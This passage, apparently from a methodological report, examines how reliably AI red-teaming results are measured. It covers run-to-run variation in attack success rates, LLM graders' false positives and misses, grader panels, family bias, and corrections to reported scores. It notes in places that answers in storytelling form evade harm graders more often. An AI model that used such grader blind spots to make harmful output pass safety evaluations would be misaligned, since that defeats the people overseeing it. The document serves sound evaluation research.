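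Petri, an open-source tool for testing model behaviour, has a similar structure. Anthropic launched it in October 2025 and has since handed its development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation tools. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the tool includes more than 170 short scenarios. For each scenario, an auditor model, which acts as the attacker, invents a user, writes the target's system prompt and conducts the conversation. When the target resists, the auditor can return to an earlier point and try another approach. Every target therefore starts from the same scenarios but has different conversations.

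In Petri, each scenario produces one conversation unless the user asks for repeats. Meridian Labs' *Running Audits* suggests repeats as an option for additional confidence and uses five in its example, but doesn't recommend a particular number. The software averages repeated scores by default, but users can choose the highest instead, which makes the result more like an any-of-$K$ rate than an average.

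Meridian Labs advises users to look at differences between runs rather than absolute scores, because graders are imperfectly calibrated. This helps if the grader is too harsh or too lenient on both models by the same amount, but not with random error, since the difference between two independent scores is noisier than either score alone. Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* also tells users to check first for failed audits, such as conversations that went in circles, and to drop or rerun them because the target's scores are noise. However, if a scenario fails for only one model, dropping it from that model's results alone leaves the models with different sets of scenarios.

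### How much published runs have differed

Monteuuis and colleagues tested four attack methods on five open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They generated the attacks with five random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices. In most settings, the highest and lowest success rates across the five seeds were at most 20 percentage points apart, but in one setting they were 50 points apart.

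We can learn little about variation between runs from these figures because the test set contained only ten requests. If each request independently had a 50% chance of success, the best and worst of five runs would still differ by about 37 percentage points on average. A spread of 20 points is therefore unremarkable, and a spread of 50 points would sometimes occur by chance.

The size of the test set is unclear. An appendix calculates confidence intervals as if there were 5,000 results, from 1,000 requests with five seeds each. Ten requests with five seeds each would give 50 results, and the intervals should then be about ten times as wide. The success rates in the text (96%, 86%, 80% and 32%) fit the smaller number better, because they are all even and any rate based on 50 results must be a multiple of 2%.

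The attack methods ranked in the same order across seeds, and Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that researchers who only want to know which method is stronger need not report the seed. That may be true when the methods' success rates are far apart. But with ten requests, a different seed could easily reverse the order of two methods that differ by one success.

Monteuuis and colleagues' main score counts an attack as successful only if the grader marks it as harmful in all $k$ of $k$ evaluations, whereas an any-of-$K$ rate requires only one success. If the grader marks an answer as harmful 90% of the time, the chance of ten harmful verdicts in a row is $0.9^{10}$, or 35%. The score fell by 12 to 24 points when they required ten verdicts instead of one, and they describe the single-verdict rate as inflated. But the two rates measure different things, and a stricter requirement will lower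 the score whenever verdicts vary, so the fall doesn't show that the single-verdict rate was wrong.

The same problem affects the paper's most striking result. With the grader at temperature zero, ten verdicts gave the same score as one. Raising the grader's temperature to 1.0 cut the ten-verdict score for a multi-message attack from 86% to 32%. The paper's introduction describes this 54-point effect as an inflation of the single-verdict rate, but the results show a fall in the ten-verdict score. The single-verdict rate may have changed far less. If the grader still judged each of the answers behind the 86% harmful about 91% of the time, requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row would produce the 32%, while the single-verdict rate would be 78%. The experiment still shows that testers should report the grader's temperature, particularly if they require several verdicts. A grader at temperature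 zero gives more consistent verdicts, but it can repeat the same mistake every time.

Bhatt, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Large Empirical Case Study*, used a search program to look for attacks on an AI agent built on GPT-4o-mini. They tried two versions of the program with the same five seeds and counted "findings", cases that set off an automatic detector:

| Seed | Simple version | Detailed version |
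|---|---|---|
| 42 | 2 | 16 |
| 123 | 0 | 0 |
| 456 | 1 | 1 |
| 789 | 3 | 4 |
| 1337 | 3 | 2 |
| Mean | 1.8 | 4.6 |

The detailed version's whole advantage comes from one run, seed 42. With that run included, the detailed version appears more than twice as productive as the simple one, but without it, its mean is 1.75. A tester who used only seed 42 would have reported eight times as many findings for the detailed version as for the simple one, while a tester who used only seed 1337 would have preferred the simple version.

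The table doesn't support Bhatt and colleagues' summary of the result as an eightfold variation between seeds. The 16 findings are 3.5 times the detailed version's mean of 4.6. Eight matches the ratio of 16 to 2, but that ratio compares two versions of the program on the same seed. The simple version's counts vary about as much as counts of rare independent events would. Only the detailed version shows any sign of extra variation between runs, and that sign comes from one run. Between 70% and 90% of findings across the paper's experiments were false alarms, so the counts are a poor guide to how many attacks worked.

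Bhatt and colleagues suggest that the average settled after three or four seeds, but acknowledge that this rests on one ordering of the seeds. If seed 42 had come last, the running average for the detailed version would have been 1.67 after three seeds and 1.75 after four, then jumped to 4.6 after the fifth. Most of their other experiments used seed 42 alone. In one, giving the program bonus points for promising behaviour cut its findings from 16 to 1, which they call a 94% collapse. The other four seeds each produced between 0 and 4 findings without any bonus, so much of the collapse may only reflect seed 42's unusually high count before the bonus was added.

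He and colleagues repeated a small part of their scam test three times, with three agents in two groups of scenarios. Across the six combinations of agent and group, the standard deviation of the attack success rate ranged from 0 to 11.5 points and averaged 7.1. Judging by the success rates, the groups contained about ten and six scenarios. With ten scenarios, a standard deviation of 5.8 points means that one run differed from the other two by a single success. The software determined success from records of what the agent did, so grader error can't explain the differences. He and colleagues attribute them entirely to the attacker model, but the agents' sampling could also have contributed.

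The researchers argue that the full results are stable because the whole test is much larger. This is reasonable if each conversation is independent, as it seems to be when the attacker model starts afresh for each scenario. A standard deviation of 7.1 points in groups of about eight scenarios would then shrink to about 1.6 points over the 160 Chinese scenarios. But the 7.1 figure is only a rough estimate because it comes from three repeats. If the scores follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval runs from about half the observed value to six times it. The researchers also did not repeat the full test, which would have shown directly whether whole runs differ. On the Chinese scenarios, the agent built on GPT-6 had the lowest success rate, 16.9%, followed by GPT-5.4 with 18.1%. The difference is two scenarios out of 160, and another run could easily reverse it.

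## What an LLM grader gets wrong

The scam test could count successes from records of what the agents did. Most red-team tests have only the text of an answer, so a language model has to judge from it whether the attack succeeded. The grader can miss a real success or mark a failed attack as successful.

### From grader errors to the reported rate

A grader's sensitivity is the share of truly successful attacks that it marks as successful. Its false positive rate is the share of truly failed attacks that it marks as successful. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 attacks truly succeed, and that the grader has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%. On average it will mark 80 of the 100 successes and 45 of the 900 failures, so the reported ASR is 12.5% instead of 10%. In general, if $\alpha$ is the true success rate, $\mathrm{Se}$ the sensitivity and $\mathrm{FPR}$ the false positive rate,

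$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}] = \mathrm{Se}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

The first term is the real successes that the grader catches, and the second is the failures that it mistakes for successes.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the expected score is too high when the true rate is below $\mathrm{FPR}/(\mathrm{FPR}+1-\mathrm{Se})$ and too low when it is above. For the grader in the example, the crossover is at 20%. A model with a true rate of 60% would score 50% on average, and a model with a true rate of 1% would score 5.75%, nearly six times the true rate. False positives therefore matter most for well-defended models, because almost every attack on them fails and the grader could count any of those failures as a success. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the same formula and concludes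 that the raw score is unbiased only if the grader is perfect. The errors also cancel at the crossover, but a tester would have to know the true rate to recognize this.

Grader error also shrinks the measured gaps between models. In the example, each extra point of true success adds only 0.75 points to the measured ASR, so a true gap of 20 points would appear as 15. This assumes that the grader has the same error rates on both models, which is often untrue.

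The formula has large effects with real graders. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, ran four graders on 596 answers, each of which three people had labelled. One was the HarmBench classifier, a model that its developers trained specifically to grade answers. The others were small general-purpose models with a short yes-or-no prompt. Gao reports each grader's sensitivity and precision, which is the share of marked answers that are real successes. The other figures in this table follow from those two:

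| Grader | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Resulting ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 16% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 13% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 1% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 1% | 3% |

According to the human labels, the rate was 45%. Gao did not tune the prompts for the general-purpose models, so better wording might have reduced their misses.

Precision depends on the true success rate as well as on the grader. The grader with 80% sensitivity and a 5% false positive rate has a precision of 94% if half of all attacks succeed, 64% if a tenth succeed and only 14% if one in a hundred succeeds. Precision measured on a weak target model is therefore a poor guide to what share of the reported successes against a strong one are real.

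### High agreement can hide a failing grader

Testers often justify a grader by how often it agrees with people or with another grader. If 95% of attacks fail, a grader that marks every attack as failed will agree with people 95% of the time and have a sensitivity of zero.

In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) combined 100 harmful requests with nine published types of attack and sent the resulting 900 prompts to two target models. Eight graders sorted the same answers into refusals, evasions, compliance and gibberish. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the share of answers marked as compliance ranged from 1.0% with Llama 3.1 8B as grader to 24.8% with gpt-oss-20b. For Gemma 3 12B, Llama marked none of the 900 answers as compliance. It still agreed with the reference grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 78.0% of them, because the reference grader had marked about 72% as refusals and Llama marked most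 of those as refusals too.

According to the reference, 128 answers in that set were compliant. Llama marked 96 of them as evasions and the other 32 as refusals. Bin Safi's instructions to the graders defined an evasion as an answer that deflects into fiction, role-play or an educational overview without harmful detail. Several of the attacks draw out harmful detail in those same forms. The smaller graders seem to have judged the answers by their form, although Bin Safi did not test this explanation directly.

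Bin Safi repeated the comparison on two more sets of 900 answers. Without the three worst graders, which all had 8 or 9 billion parameters, the highest compliance rate in each set was 1.7 to 2.8 times the lowest. That is far less than a factor of 25, but one model's rate was still either 12% or 25%, depending on the grader.

The reference grader is also a language model, so these figures measure how often the graders disagree, not how often they are wrong. In a small check, people put compliance at 27.1% and 28.2% on the two main sets, while the reference put it at 16.5% and 14.9% on the same answers. The human estimates have margins of error of more than ten points, but they suggest that the reference missed real successes too.

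Statisticians have measures that subtract the agreement expected by chance. The best known is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement that two graders would reach by chance, given how often each uses each label. Kappa is 0 for the grader that marks everything as failed. But it was 0.45 for Llama on the Gemma answers, a figure that many researchers would call moderate agreement, because Llama could still tell many refusals from evasions. A simple count of how often Llama used each label would have exposed the problem immediately.

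In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) gave six graders the same answers in six languages. For advice in regulated fields such as finance, one grader's verdicts on whether the answer was a refusal matched across languages 99.9% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.00. Hardly any of the answers were refusals, so there was almost no opportunity for the verdicts to differ. When one label dominates like this, near-perfect raw agreement is no evidence that a grader is good. Alpha also becomes unstable, so a low value doesn't prove that the grader is bad.

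False successes and misses can also cancel in the total. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six graders on answers that people had labelled. On 330 answers without plain refusals, the grader from JailbreakBench matched the human labels 85.5% of the time, but only 64.7% of the answers it marked as successes were also successes in the human labels. These figures imply about 30 false successes and 18 misses. The resulting ASR was 26%, against 22% from the human labels. That total looks acceptable, but about a third of the marked answers would mislead someone who read them to learn how the model fails.

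### Inconsistency, systematic error and unclear definitions

An LLM grader may give the wrong verdict because its verdicts vary at random, because it consistently misclassifies a certain kind of answer, or because nobody has settled what counts as a success, and each of these problems needs a different remedy.

Random inconsistency in an LLM grader's verdicts mostly affects small samples. Bin Safi ran the reference grader three times on every answer, and the three verdicts differed for 12.1% of answers in one set and 9.9% in the other. The overall compliance rate in the first set still stayed between 16.6% and 17.0%, because changes in opposite directions cancelled out across 900 answers. A cell of ten attacks is too small for the changes to cancel out reliably. Taking a majority vote over repeated verdicts reduces the inconsistency.

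Repetition doesn't correct systematic error. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers in different styles. A person who labelled the storytelling versions without seeing the original labels matched them on every answer. The HarmBench classifier, however, missed 36% of the harmful answers in storytelling form, up from 12% in their original form. Another grader, ShieldGemma, went from missing 50% to missing 70%. Llama Guard 3 missed slightly fewer harmful answers but wrongly marked more harmless ones as harmful. Rewriting the answers as bullet points made all four graders slightly more accurate.

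The sample had only 50 harmful answers. The HarmBench classifier missed 6 of them in the ordinary style and 18 in the storytelling style. The storytelling style also lowered the classifier's false positive rate from 22% to 14%. With these error rates, a model with a true success rate of 20% would score 35% if it answered in an ordinary style and 24% if it told stories. Attacks that ask for fiction are common, so testers will often see answers in this style.

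Unclear definitions can change even more verdicts. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) studied graders that compare an AI agent's actions with a written safety policy. They ran identical prompts several times to measure random variation, reworded the policy while three people checked that its meaning was unchanged, and then replaced a strict policy with a lenient one. For four low-cost models, rewording changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the random variation. Moving from the strict policy to the lenient one changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, nearly all from unsafe to safe. These changes were correct because the definition had changed. But two research groups that each write their own policy can get results that differ by that much even if neither grader makes a mistake.

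The graders in Mu's comparison also define success differently. JailbreakRadar counts an answer as a success if it is relevant and offers any of the requested information or a willingness to provide it. StrongReject gives a high score only if the answer is specific and convincing. A vague but willing answer therefore counts as a success under JailbreakRadar but scores low under StrongReject.

Bin Safi's results show how small grading decisions add up. Some target answers reversed the request, for instance by explaining how to protect card data when the request was about stealing it. Counting these as evasions instead of refusals raised one grader's non-refusal rate by 8.9 points. After one other rule change and the reconciliation of three grading sessions, the rate had risen from 42.3% to 58.7%, while the compliance rate hardly moved. A paper that defines success as any answer other than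 a refusal could have reported either figure for the same answers.

### Fixed rules in a vulnerability scanner

Some tools still grade by fixed rules, such as searching for typical refusal phrases. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman et al., 2026) examined 25 attack categories in Garak, a widely used program that sends prepared attacks to a model and reports success rates. Most of Garak's built-in graders (82%) follow fixed rules. The paper compared the default graders' verdicts on answers from three target models with verdicts from Grok 4.1, a language model. The two disagreed on more than 5% of answers in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six.

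The 5% threshold is low, and disagreements in opposite directions can leave the ASR nearly unchanged, so "unstable" does not always mean that the category's score is wrong. The experiment mostly compared rules with a language model, so it offers little evidence about how much two LLM graders would differ. In one category the disagreement reached 97%. Random mistakes are unlikely to produce such a high figure, so the rule and the language model more likely used nearly opposite definitions of success.

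Erez and colleagues used another language model, GPT-5.2, to check which grader was more accurate. In the 22 unstable categories, Grok agreed with GPT-5.2 on 89% of answers and the default rule-based graders agreed with it on 72%. Two language models may share mistakes, which would favour Grok in this comparison. The paper's first author labelled 200 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% of them. GPT-5.2 had wrongly marked ten failures as successes and four successes as failures. Given the 17-point difference, Grok is probably more accurate on average, although the rule-based graders did better in four categories.

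### What accuracy near chance means

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) tested four graders from 2024 (the HarmBench classifier, Aegis-Guard, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3) against human labels. The study used five attack methods to send 100 HarmBench requests to four open models, and collected 6,642 human labels for the answers (6,442 in one place in the introduction). On a subset of 2,746 answers, the graders' average accuracy was 57% according to the text and 53% according to a caption, where guessing would give 50%. Changing the cutoff for a success did not help, because the graders' scores for harmful and harmless answers overlapped almost completely.

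This error rate reflects how Schwinn and colleagues chose the answers, so it does not apply generally. They first ran another grader, a version of StrongReject, over all the attacks' output, and people labelled only the answers it marked as harmful. This was a sensible way to save money, since most attacks end in an obvious refusal, but it removed the answers that any grader would get right and kept those that had already misled one. If graders tend to make the same mistakes, the other four graders will do unusually badly on such a sample. They also balanced the 2,746 answers so that half were harmful, which is seldom the case in real test results.

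If an attack produces 1,000 answers and 900 are plain refusals that a grader always recognises, the grader can be right on only half of the other 100 and still be right on 95% of all the answers. The graders' high accuracy in earlier studies and their near-chance accuracy here can therefore both be correct.

Across several of these studies, the HarmBench classifier's accuracy depended heavily on which answers it graded. It was 90% on the 596 answers Gao took from the classifier's own validation set, 88% on a mixed set in Mu's comparison, and 83% on the unaltered answers in the study by Eiras and colleagues. In the study by Schwinn and colleagues, it was 45% on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to unaltered requests and 58% on those of a larger Gemma model.

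According to the human labels, 5,205 (78%) of the 6,642 answers that StrongReject, the fifth grader, had marked as harmful were harmless. The paper calls this sample relatively balanced and reports 78% harmful and 22% harmless, but the percentages appear to be swapped, because it counts only 1,437 harmful answers. StrongReject's precision of 22% applies only to this mixture of attacks and models. But an ASR counts only marked answers as successes, so mistakes among them matter far more than accuracy on refusals. Nobody labelled the answers that StrongReject had passed as safe, so the study can't show how many real successes the grader missed.

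Mu's results are more encouraging and show that a grader can do better than guessing on hard answers. The best grader, JADES, breaks a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer on each. It agreed with people on 92.3% of the first set, with a false positive rate of 5.8%. JADES's developers had created that set, but JADES did even better on the second, which came from a different group and contained no plain refusals. There it agreed with people on 95.2%, with a false positive rate of 3.9%.

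### How false successes build up

False successes build up over repeated tries just as real ones do. Suppose that a model refuses every time, and that the grader wrongly marks 2% of its refusals, independently on each try. The chance of at least one false success in 50 tries is $1-0.98^{50}$, so this perfectly safe model would have a one-shot rate of about 2% and an any-of-50 rate of about 64%. The chance of a false success on one request grows quickly with both the false positive rate and the number of tries:

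| False positive rate | 10 tries | 50 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | over 99% |
| 2% | 18% | 64% | over 99% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | over 99% |

Missed successes matter less as the number of tries per request grows. If three tries at a request truly succeed, a grader with 65% sensitivity will catch at least one of them 96% of the time, provided its misses are independent. Heavy sampling therefore tends to raise the reported success rate.

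The table is close to a worst case, because a grader's mistakes on similar answers are not independent. If the 2% comes from two requests in 100 whose refusals the grader always gets wrong, the any-of-50 rate stays at 2%. The false positive rate is probably lower on plain refusals than on the ambiguous answers that researchers choose for testing graders. A tester can measure how false positives accumulate by sending a model requests it is known to refuse, trying each one the full number of times, and having a person read every answer the grader flags.

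Schwinn and colleagues found signs of this build-up in one of their attacks, which tries a request up to 10,000 times with random changes to its spelling. In one comparison, it had the highest ASR before they adjusted for false positives and the lowest afterwards. They adjusted by multiplying the ASR by the grader's precision. This is crude, but the change in ranking is a reason not to trust a single marked answer among thousands. They recommend collecting several marked answers for each request instead of stopping at the first. This makes it more likely that at least one is real, though it helps less if the grader keeps making the same mistake.

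### When people disagree

All these error rates treat human labels as the truth, but people also disagree with each other. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026), two people and an LLM grader labeled the same 1,050 answers. The two people agreed on 92.6% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.66, but one marked 161 (15.3%) as harmful and the other marked 103 (9.8%), while the grader marked 163.

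Whether this grader is accurate depends on which person's labels are correct. The published figures imply a false positive rate of 2.8% if the first person's are correct and 7.3% if the second person's are. The grader's overall rate is almost the same as the first person's but more than 50% higher than the second's.

In other studies, people agreed much more closely. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), two people labelled 185 answers to harmful requests, using the same written criteria as the graders. Excluding two answers with an uncertain rating, they agreed on whether the answer was unsafe in 182 of 183 cases. Compared with the final human labels, two LLM graders each missed one unsafe answer, and they wrongly marked six and seven safe answers as unsafe. Because false positives outnumbered misses, both graders would have overstated the ASR.

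At the other extreme, *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports a kappa of only 0.55 among people who rated how harmful a set of prompts was. The researchers deliberately chose borderline prompts that a strong safety classifier had got wrong. Human agreement, like grader accuracy, depends on how many borderline cases the sample contains, so a figure from one set of answers doesn't show that the labels on another are reliable.

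Disagreement between careful people limits what any grader can achieve. Even a perfect grader would need a rule for answers that are partial, vague or contain false information. Schwinn and colleagues, for example, told their labellers to count an answer as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if its instructions would not work. That rule is reasonable for studying refusals but poor for estimating how much real help an attacker gets. Where the criteria don't cover such cases, part of the apparent grader error comes from the incomplete definition.

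### Panels and stronger graders

A common response to unreliable graders is to use several and take a majority vote. If the graders' mistakes were independent, the majority vote of three graders that are each right 80% of the time would be right 90% of the time, and the majority vote of nine would be right 98% of the time.

The mistakes of language models are not independent. If the errors of $k$ graders have an average correlation of $\rho$, the panel is worth roughly

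$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent graders. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine models from seven families. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and 100 people had labelled each example. With an average correlation of 0.39, the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent ones. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two other sets of examples, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

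*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a similar loss among ten graders that chose the better of two answers. The ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent graders, and varying the model family or prompt style did not remove their shared errors. Neither study is about safety, where graders' errors could be more or less correlated. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that pairs of LLM graders gave conflicting safety labels to 10% to 20% of a public dataset. These graders don't all make the same mistakes, but a panel can only correct a mistake that most of its members avoid.

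Using several LLM graders doesn't always correct their errors in red teaming either. On some requests in the study by Schwinn and colleagues, the four graders agreed almost unanimously, but human judgments contradicted them. When Erez and colleagues combined three language models, their majority vote matched the verifier on 88.1% of answers, and the best single model matched it on 89.3%.

A panel can still be useful to a tester who has no human labels to show which grader is best. In Bin Safi's test, Llama 3.1 8B never marked a response as compliant, but two better graders would outvote a grader like that. Compared with a majority vote, counting an attack as a success if any grader marks it as one raises both sensitivity and the false positive rate, and requiring unanimity lowers both.

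Stronger graders solve some of these problems. In Bin Safi's test, only small models undercounted to an extreme degree. Weng and colleagues found that a leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, changed its verdicts no more often after a rewording than it did at random. Of the verdicts that did change, about 31% were on clear cases. Size alone is not a reliable guide, since gpt-oss-20b marked slightly more answers as compliance than the 117-billion-parameter model from the same release, and other large graders confirmed most of the smaller model's verdicts.

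The grading procedure can matter as much as the model. Five of the six graders in Mu's comparison used the same underlying language model, yet they differed considerably in accuracy. JADES and StrongReject, which both divide the decision into smaller steps, agreed best with people, while the graders that gave a single overall verdict did worse. But even a strong model with a careful procedure has to apply somebody's definition of success, and it can't settle a question that the tester's instructions don't cover.

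In the category where the grader marked three successes against model A and one against model C, the one against C could easily be an error, and so could one of the three against A. If the grader has a false positive rate of 5% and its mistakes are independent, it will mark at least one of ten failed attacks as a success about 40% of the time. A person could check the four marked successes in a few minutes, but would also have to read the other sixteen answers to find any successes the grader missed.

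## When the grader errs more on one model than on another

In the hypothetical comparison, the grader counted 22 successes in 100 attacks against model A and 15 against model C. A tester who knows the grader makes mistakes might still trust the difference, because the same grader marked both models' answers. If it counts too many successes for both models, the excess cancels when the tester subtracts one score from the other. Meridian Labs' advice to compare differences relies on this kind of reasoning.

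The argument works only if the grader has the same sensitivity and false positive rate on every model. Using the same grader for all of them doesn't guarantee that, because a grader's errors depend on the text it grades, and models write differently.

### What happens when the error rates are equal

Suppose the grader does have equal error rates. If $\alpha_A$ and $\alpha_C$ are the true success rates, the expected difference between the two scores is

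$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}_A-\mathrm{ASR}_C] = (\mathrm{Se}-\mathrm{FPR})(\alpha_A-\alpha_C)$$

Statisticians call $\mathrm{Se}-\mathrm{FPR}$ Youden's $J$. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. On average, the measured gap has the right sign if $J$ is positive, but it shrinks as $J$ falls. With the error rates of the four graders in Gao's study, a true gap of 20 points would appear as about 16 points with the HarmBench classifier, 10 with Phi-3.5-mini, 3 with Qwen2.5-7B and 1 with Qwen2.5-3B. Someone who used Qwen2.5-3B would probably report that the two models were equally safe.

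If the grader's error rates were the same for both models, a gap too large to be chance would be good evidence of which model is weaker, but it would understate how much weaker. A small gap would be poor evidence that the models are alike.

### Equal models with unequal scores

Suppose that A and C are equally vulnerable, each with a true success rate of 20%, and that the grader's false positive rate is 5% on both. Model A gives harmful answers as plain instructions, and the grader catches 90% of them. Model C tends to put them in a story, and the grader catches only 55%. On average, the grader marks as successful 18 of A's 20 real successes and 4 of its 80 failures, for a total of 22. For C, it marks 11 real successes and 4 failures, for a total of 15. These are the scores in the hypothetical comparison, so the whole gap of seven points could come from the grader. Running more attacks would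 measure this gap more precisely but would not remove it.

In general, the expected gap has three parts:

$$(\mathrm{Se}_C-\mathrm{FPR}_C)(\alpha_A-\alpha_C) + \alpha_A(\mathrm{Se}_A-\mathrm{Se}_C) + (1-\alpha_A)(\mathrm{FPR}_A-\mathrm{FPR}_C)$$

The first part of the measured gap is the true gap after shrinkage, and the other two come from differences in the grader's error rates between the models. When most attacks fail, a difference in false positive rate distorts the gap more than an equal difference in sensitivity. If A's true attack success rate is 10%, a false positive rate five points higher on A than on B adds 4.5 points to the gap, while a sensitivity five points higher on A adds half a point.

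Even a grader that is equally accurate on both models can distort the comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which half of all attacks succeed against each of two models and the grader is right 80% of the time on both, yet the expected scores are 0.60 and 0.46. These figures imply that the grader catches 90% of successes against the first model and wrongly marks 30% of failures as successes, compared with 76% and 16% for the second. The scores differ because the grader's mistakes are mostly false successes on the first model and mostly missed successes on the second.

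### Evidence from red-team results

Beyer and colleagues found a real case of this in Guan and colleagues' 2024 results. The test sent 313 harmful requests to OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The automated grader marked about 12.5% of attacks as successful against o1 and 21.1% against Claude, based on counts that Beyer's group estimated from a chart. If the models were equally vulnerable, chance would produce a gap that large only about four times in a thousand.

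Guan and colleagues also had people check the answers. By the human labels, the success rates were 8% and 10%, a gap that could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.38$). The grader had overstated o1's rate by 4.5 points and Claude's by 11.1, which accounts for most of the apparent difference. The human labels are compatible with a gap of up to about 6.5 points, so they don't prove that the models were equally safe, but they do rule out the confident conclusion that the grader's scores suggested. Beyer's group adds that the original paper's broader findings hold up because they also rest on larger internal tests.

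Other cases come from work by Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues, which Chouldechova and colleagues discuss. Claude 2.1 had an unusual way of responding safely that both a rule-based grader and a GPT-4 grader often marked as harmful, though they rarely made this mistake on other models. In another test from the same work, the rule-based grader put the attack success rate at 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT grader put it at 64% and 36%. If each grader had made errors at the same rates on both models, the two graders would have ranked the models in the same order, apart from chance. The tests appear to have used only 50 requests, so chance may explain some of the reversal, but probably not all.

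The largest comparison of graders is less conclusive than its size suggests. Beyer and colleagues ran ten types of attack on 25 models and had two common graders, the HarmBench classifier and a version of StrongReject, mark the same 5,269,564 answers. StrongReject gave lower success rates throughout, as expected from its stricter definition. But the difference between the graders varied by up to 24 points across models and up to 25 points for particular attacks. It varied even among four models built from Mistral 7B.

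Nobody labelled these answers by hand, so the comparison can't show which grader was wrong about which model. The difference between two graders' scores would also vary from model to model even if each grader's error rates were constant. If one grader has a sensitivity of 95% and a false positive rate of 15%, and another has 70% and 5%, their scores will differ by 10 points on a model that never complies and by 25 points on one that always does. The 24 points show how much a published comparison can depend on the choice of grader, but they are therefore weaker evidence of differential error than the 313 human-checked requests.

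Defences can also change how a model's answers look to a grader. Beyer's group cites Hughes and colleagues, who found that graders had a higher false positive rate on models with "circuit breakers", a defence that disrupts harmful output as the model produces it. The extra false positives make the defended model look weaker than it is. The group recommends having people check about 100 answers whenever a test involves a new attack, defence or model.

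### Graders and their own model family

A grader may also be more lenient with models related to it. If a grader from C's family judges C's harmful answers more leniently, its sensitivity on C falls and C looks safer.

A grader's bias toward its own model family is difficult to measure, because the grader may be right to prefer that family's answers. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four open families choose the better of two answers to ordinary prompts, 9,312 times in all. No model judged its own answers. Comparing the support a grader gave its own family with the support it gave other families mostly measured answer quality. By that comparison, Qwen had a bias of 16 points and Yi had none, but Qwen also wrote the strongest answers in the set and Yi the weakest.

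Awuni and colleagues then compared how different graders scored the same answers. The Yi grader gave Yi's answers 49.7% of the available support, while the other three graders gave them 42.1%, so Yi's bias was 7.6 points. Qwen's bias was also 7.6 points, Gemma's was 8.4 and Llama's was 3.4. The effect remained after they controlled for human judgments of quality, although the two people whose labels they used agreed on only two thirds of the answers.

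Familiarity may explain much of this effect. Text from a grader's own family was about twice as predictable to it, word for word, as other text, and controlling for this reduced the measured effect by 61%. If graders respond to familiar wording, hiding the models' names will not help much. This is consistent with *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers in which every grader ranked its own answer more favourably than outside graders did, and hiding the identities removed only about 8% of the bias.

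Some reports of self-preference are probably exaggerated. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) describes a check in which another model's wrong answer replaces the grader's own. A grader that still votes for the wrong answer can't be favouring itself. The results show that some apparent self-preference comes from graders being unsure which answer is right.

None of these experiments involved judging harm, and the evidence from safety tests is thinner. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child-safety risks, compared the failure rates that several graders gave each model and found no strong tendency for graders to give lower rates to models from their own family. The exception was Gemini 3.1 Pro when it was used as the only grader. Its verdicts were also the least stable and agreed least with people's.

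*MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of AI counsellors, also reports no sign of family bias, but its check is weak. GPT-4o-mini graded the counsellors' messages, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite then regraded them. The graders agreed on 60% of messages from GPT-3.5 and 62% of those from Gemini 2.5, which the paper treats as evidence against bias. But if each grader were lenient with the model from its own family, agreement would fall on both models, and the two figures could still be similar. The low agreement overall is more worrying, and it was only 41% for Llama 3.1, which belongs to neither grader's family.

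Graders seem to favour models from their own family when they choose between ordinary answers, but it is unclear whether they also do so when judging harm. A tester can avoid this possible bias by using a grader unrelated to any of the models under test. That will not prevent errors caused by an answer's length, style or unusual way of refusing.

### Correcting the scores

If a tester knows the grader's error rates on a model, simple algebra can undo their effect. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. The expected score is $\mathrm{FPR} + (\mathrm{Se}-\mathrm{FPR})\,\alpha$, so solving for the true rate gives

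$$\hat\alpha = \frac{\mathrm{ASR}-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{Se}-\mathrm{FPR}}$$

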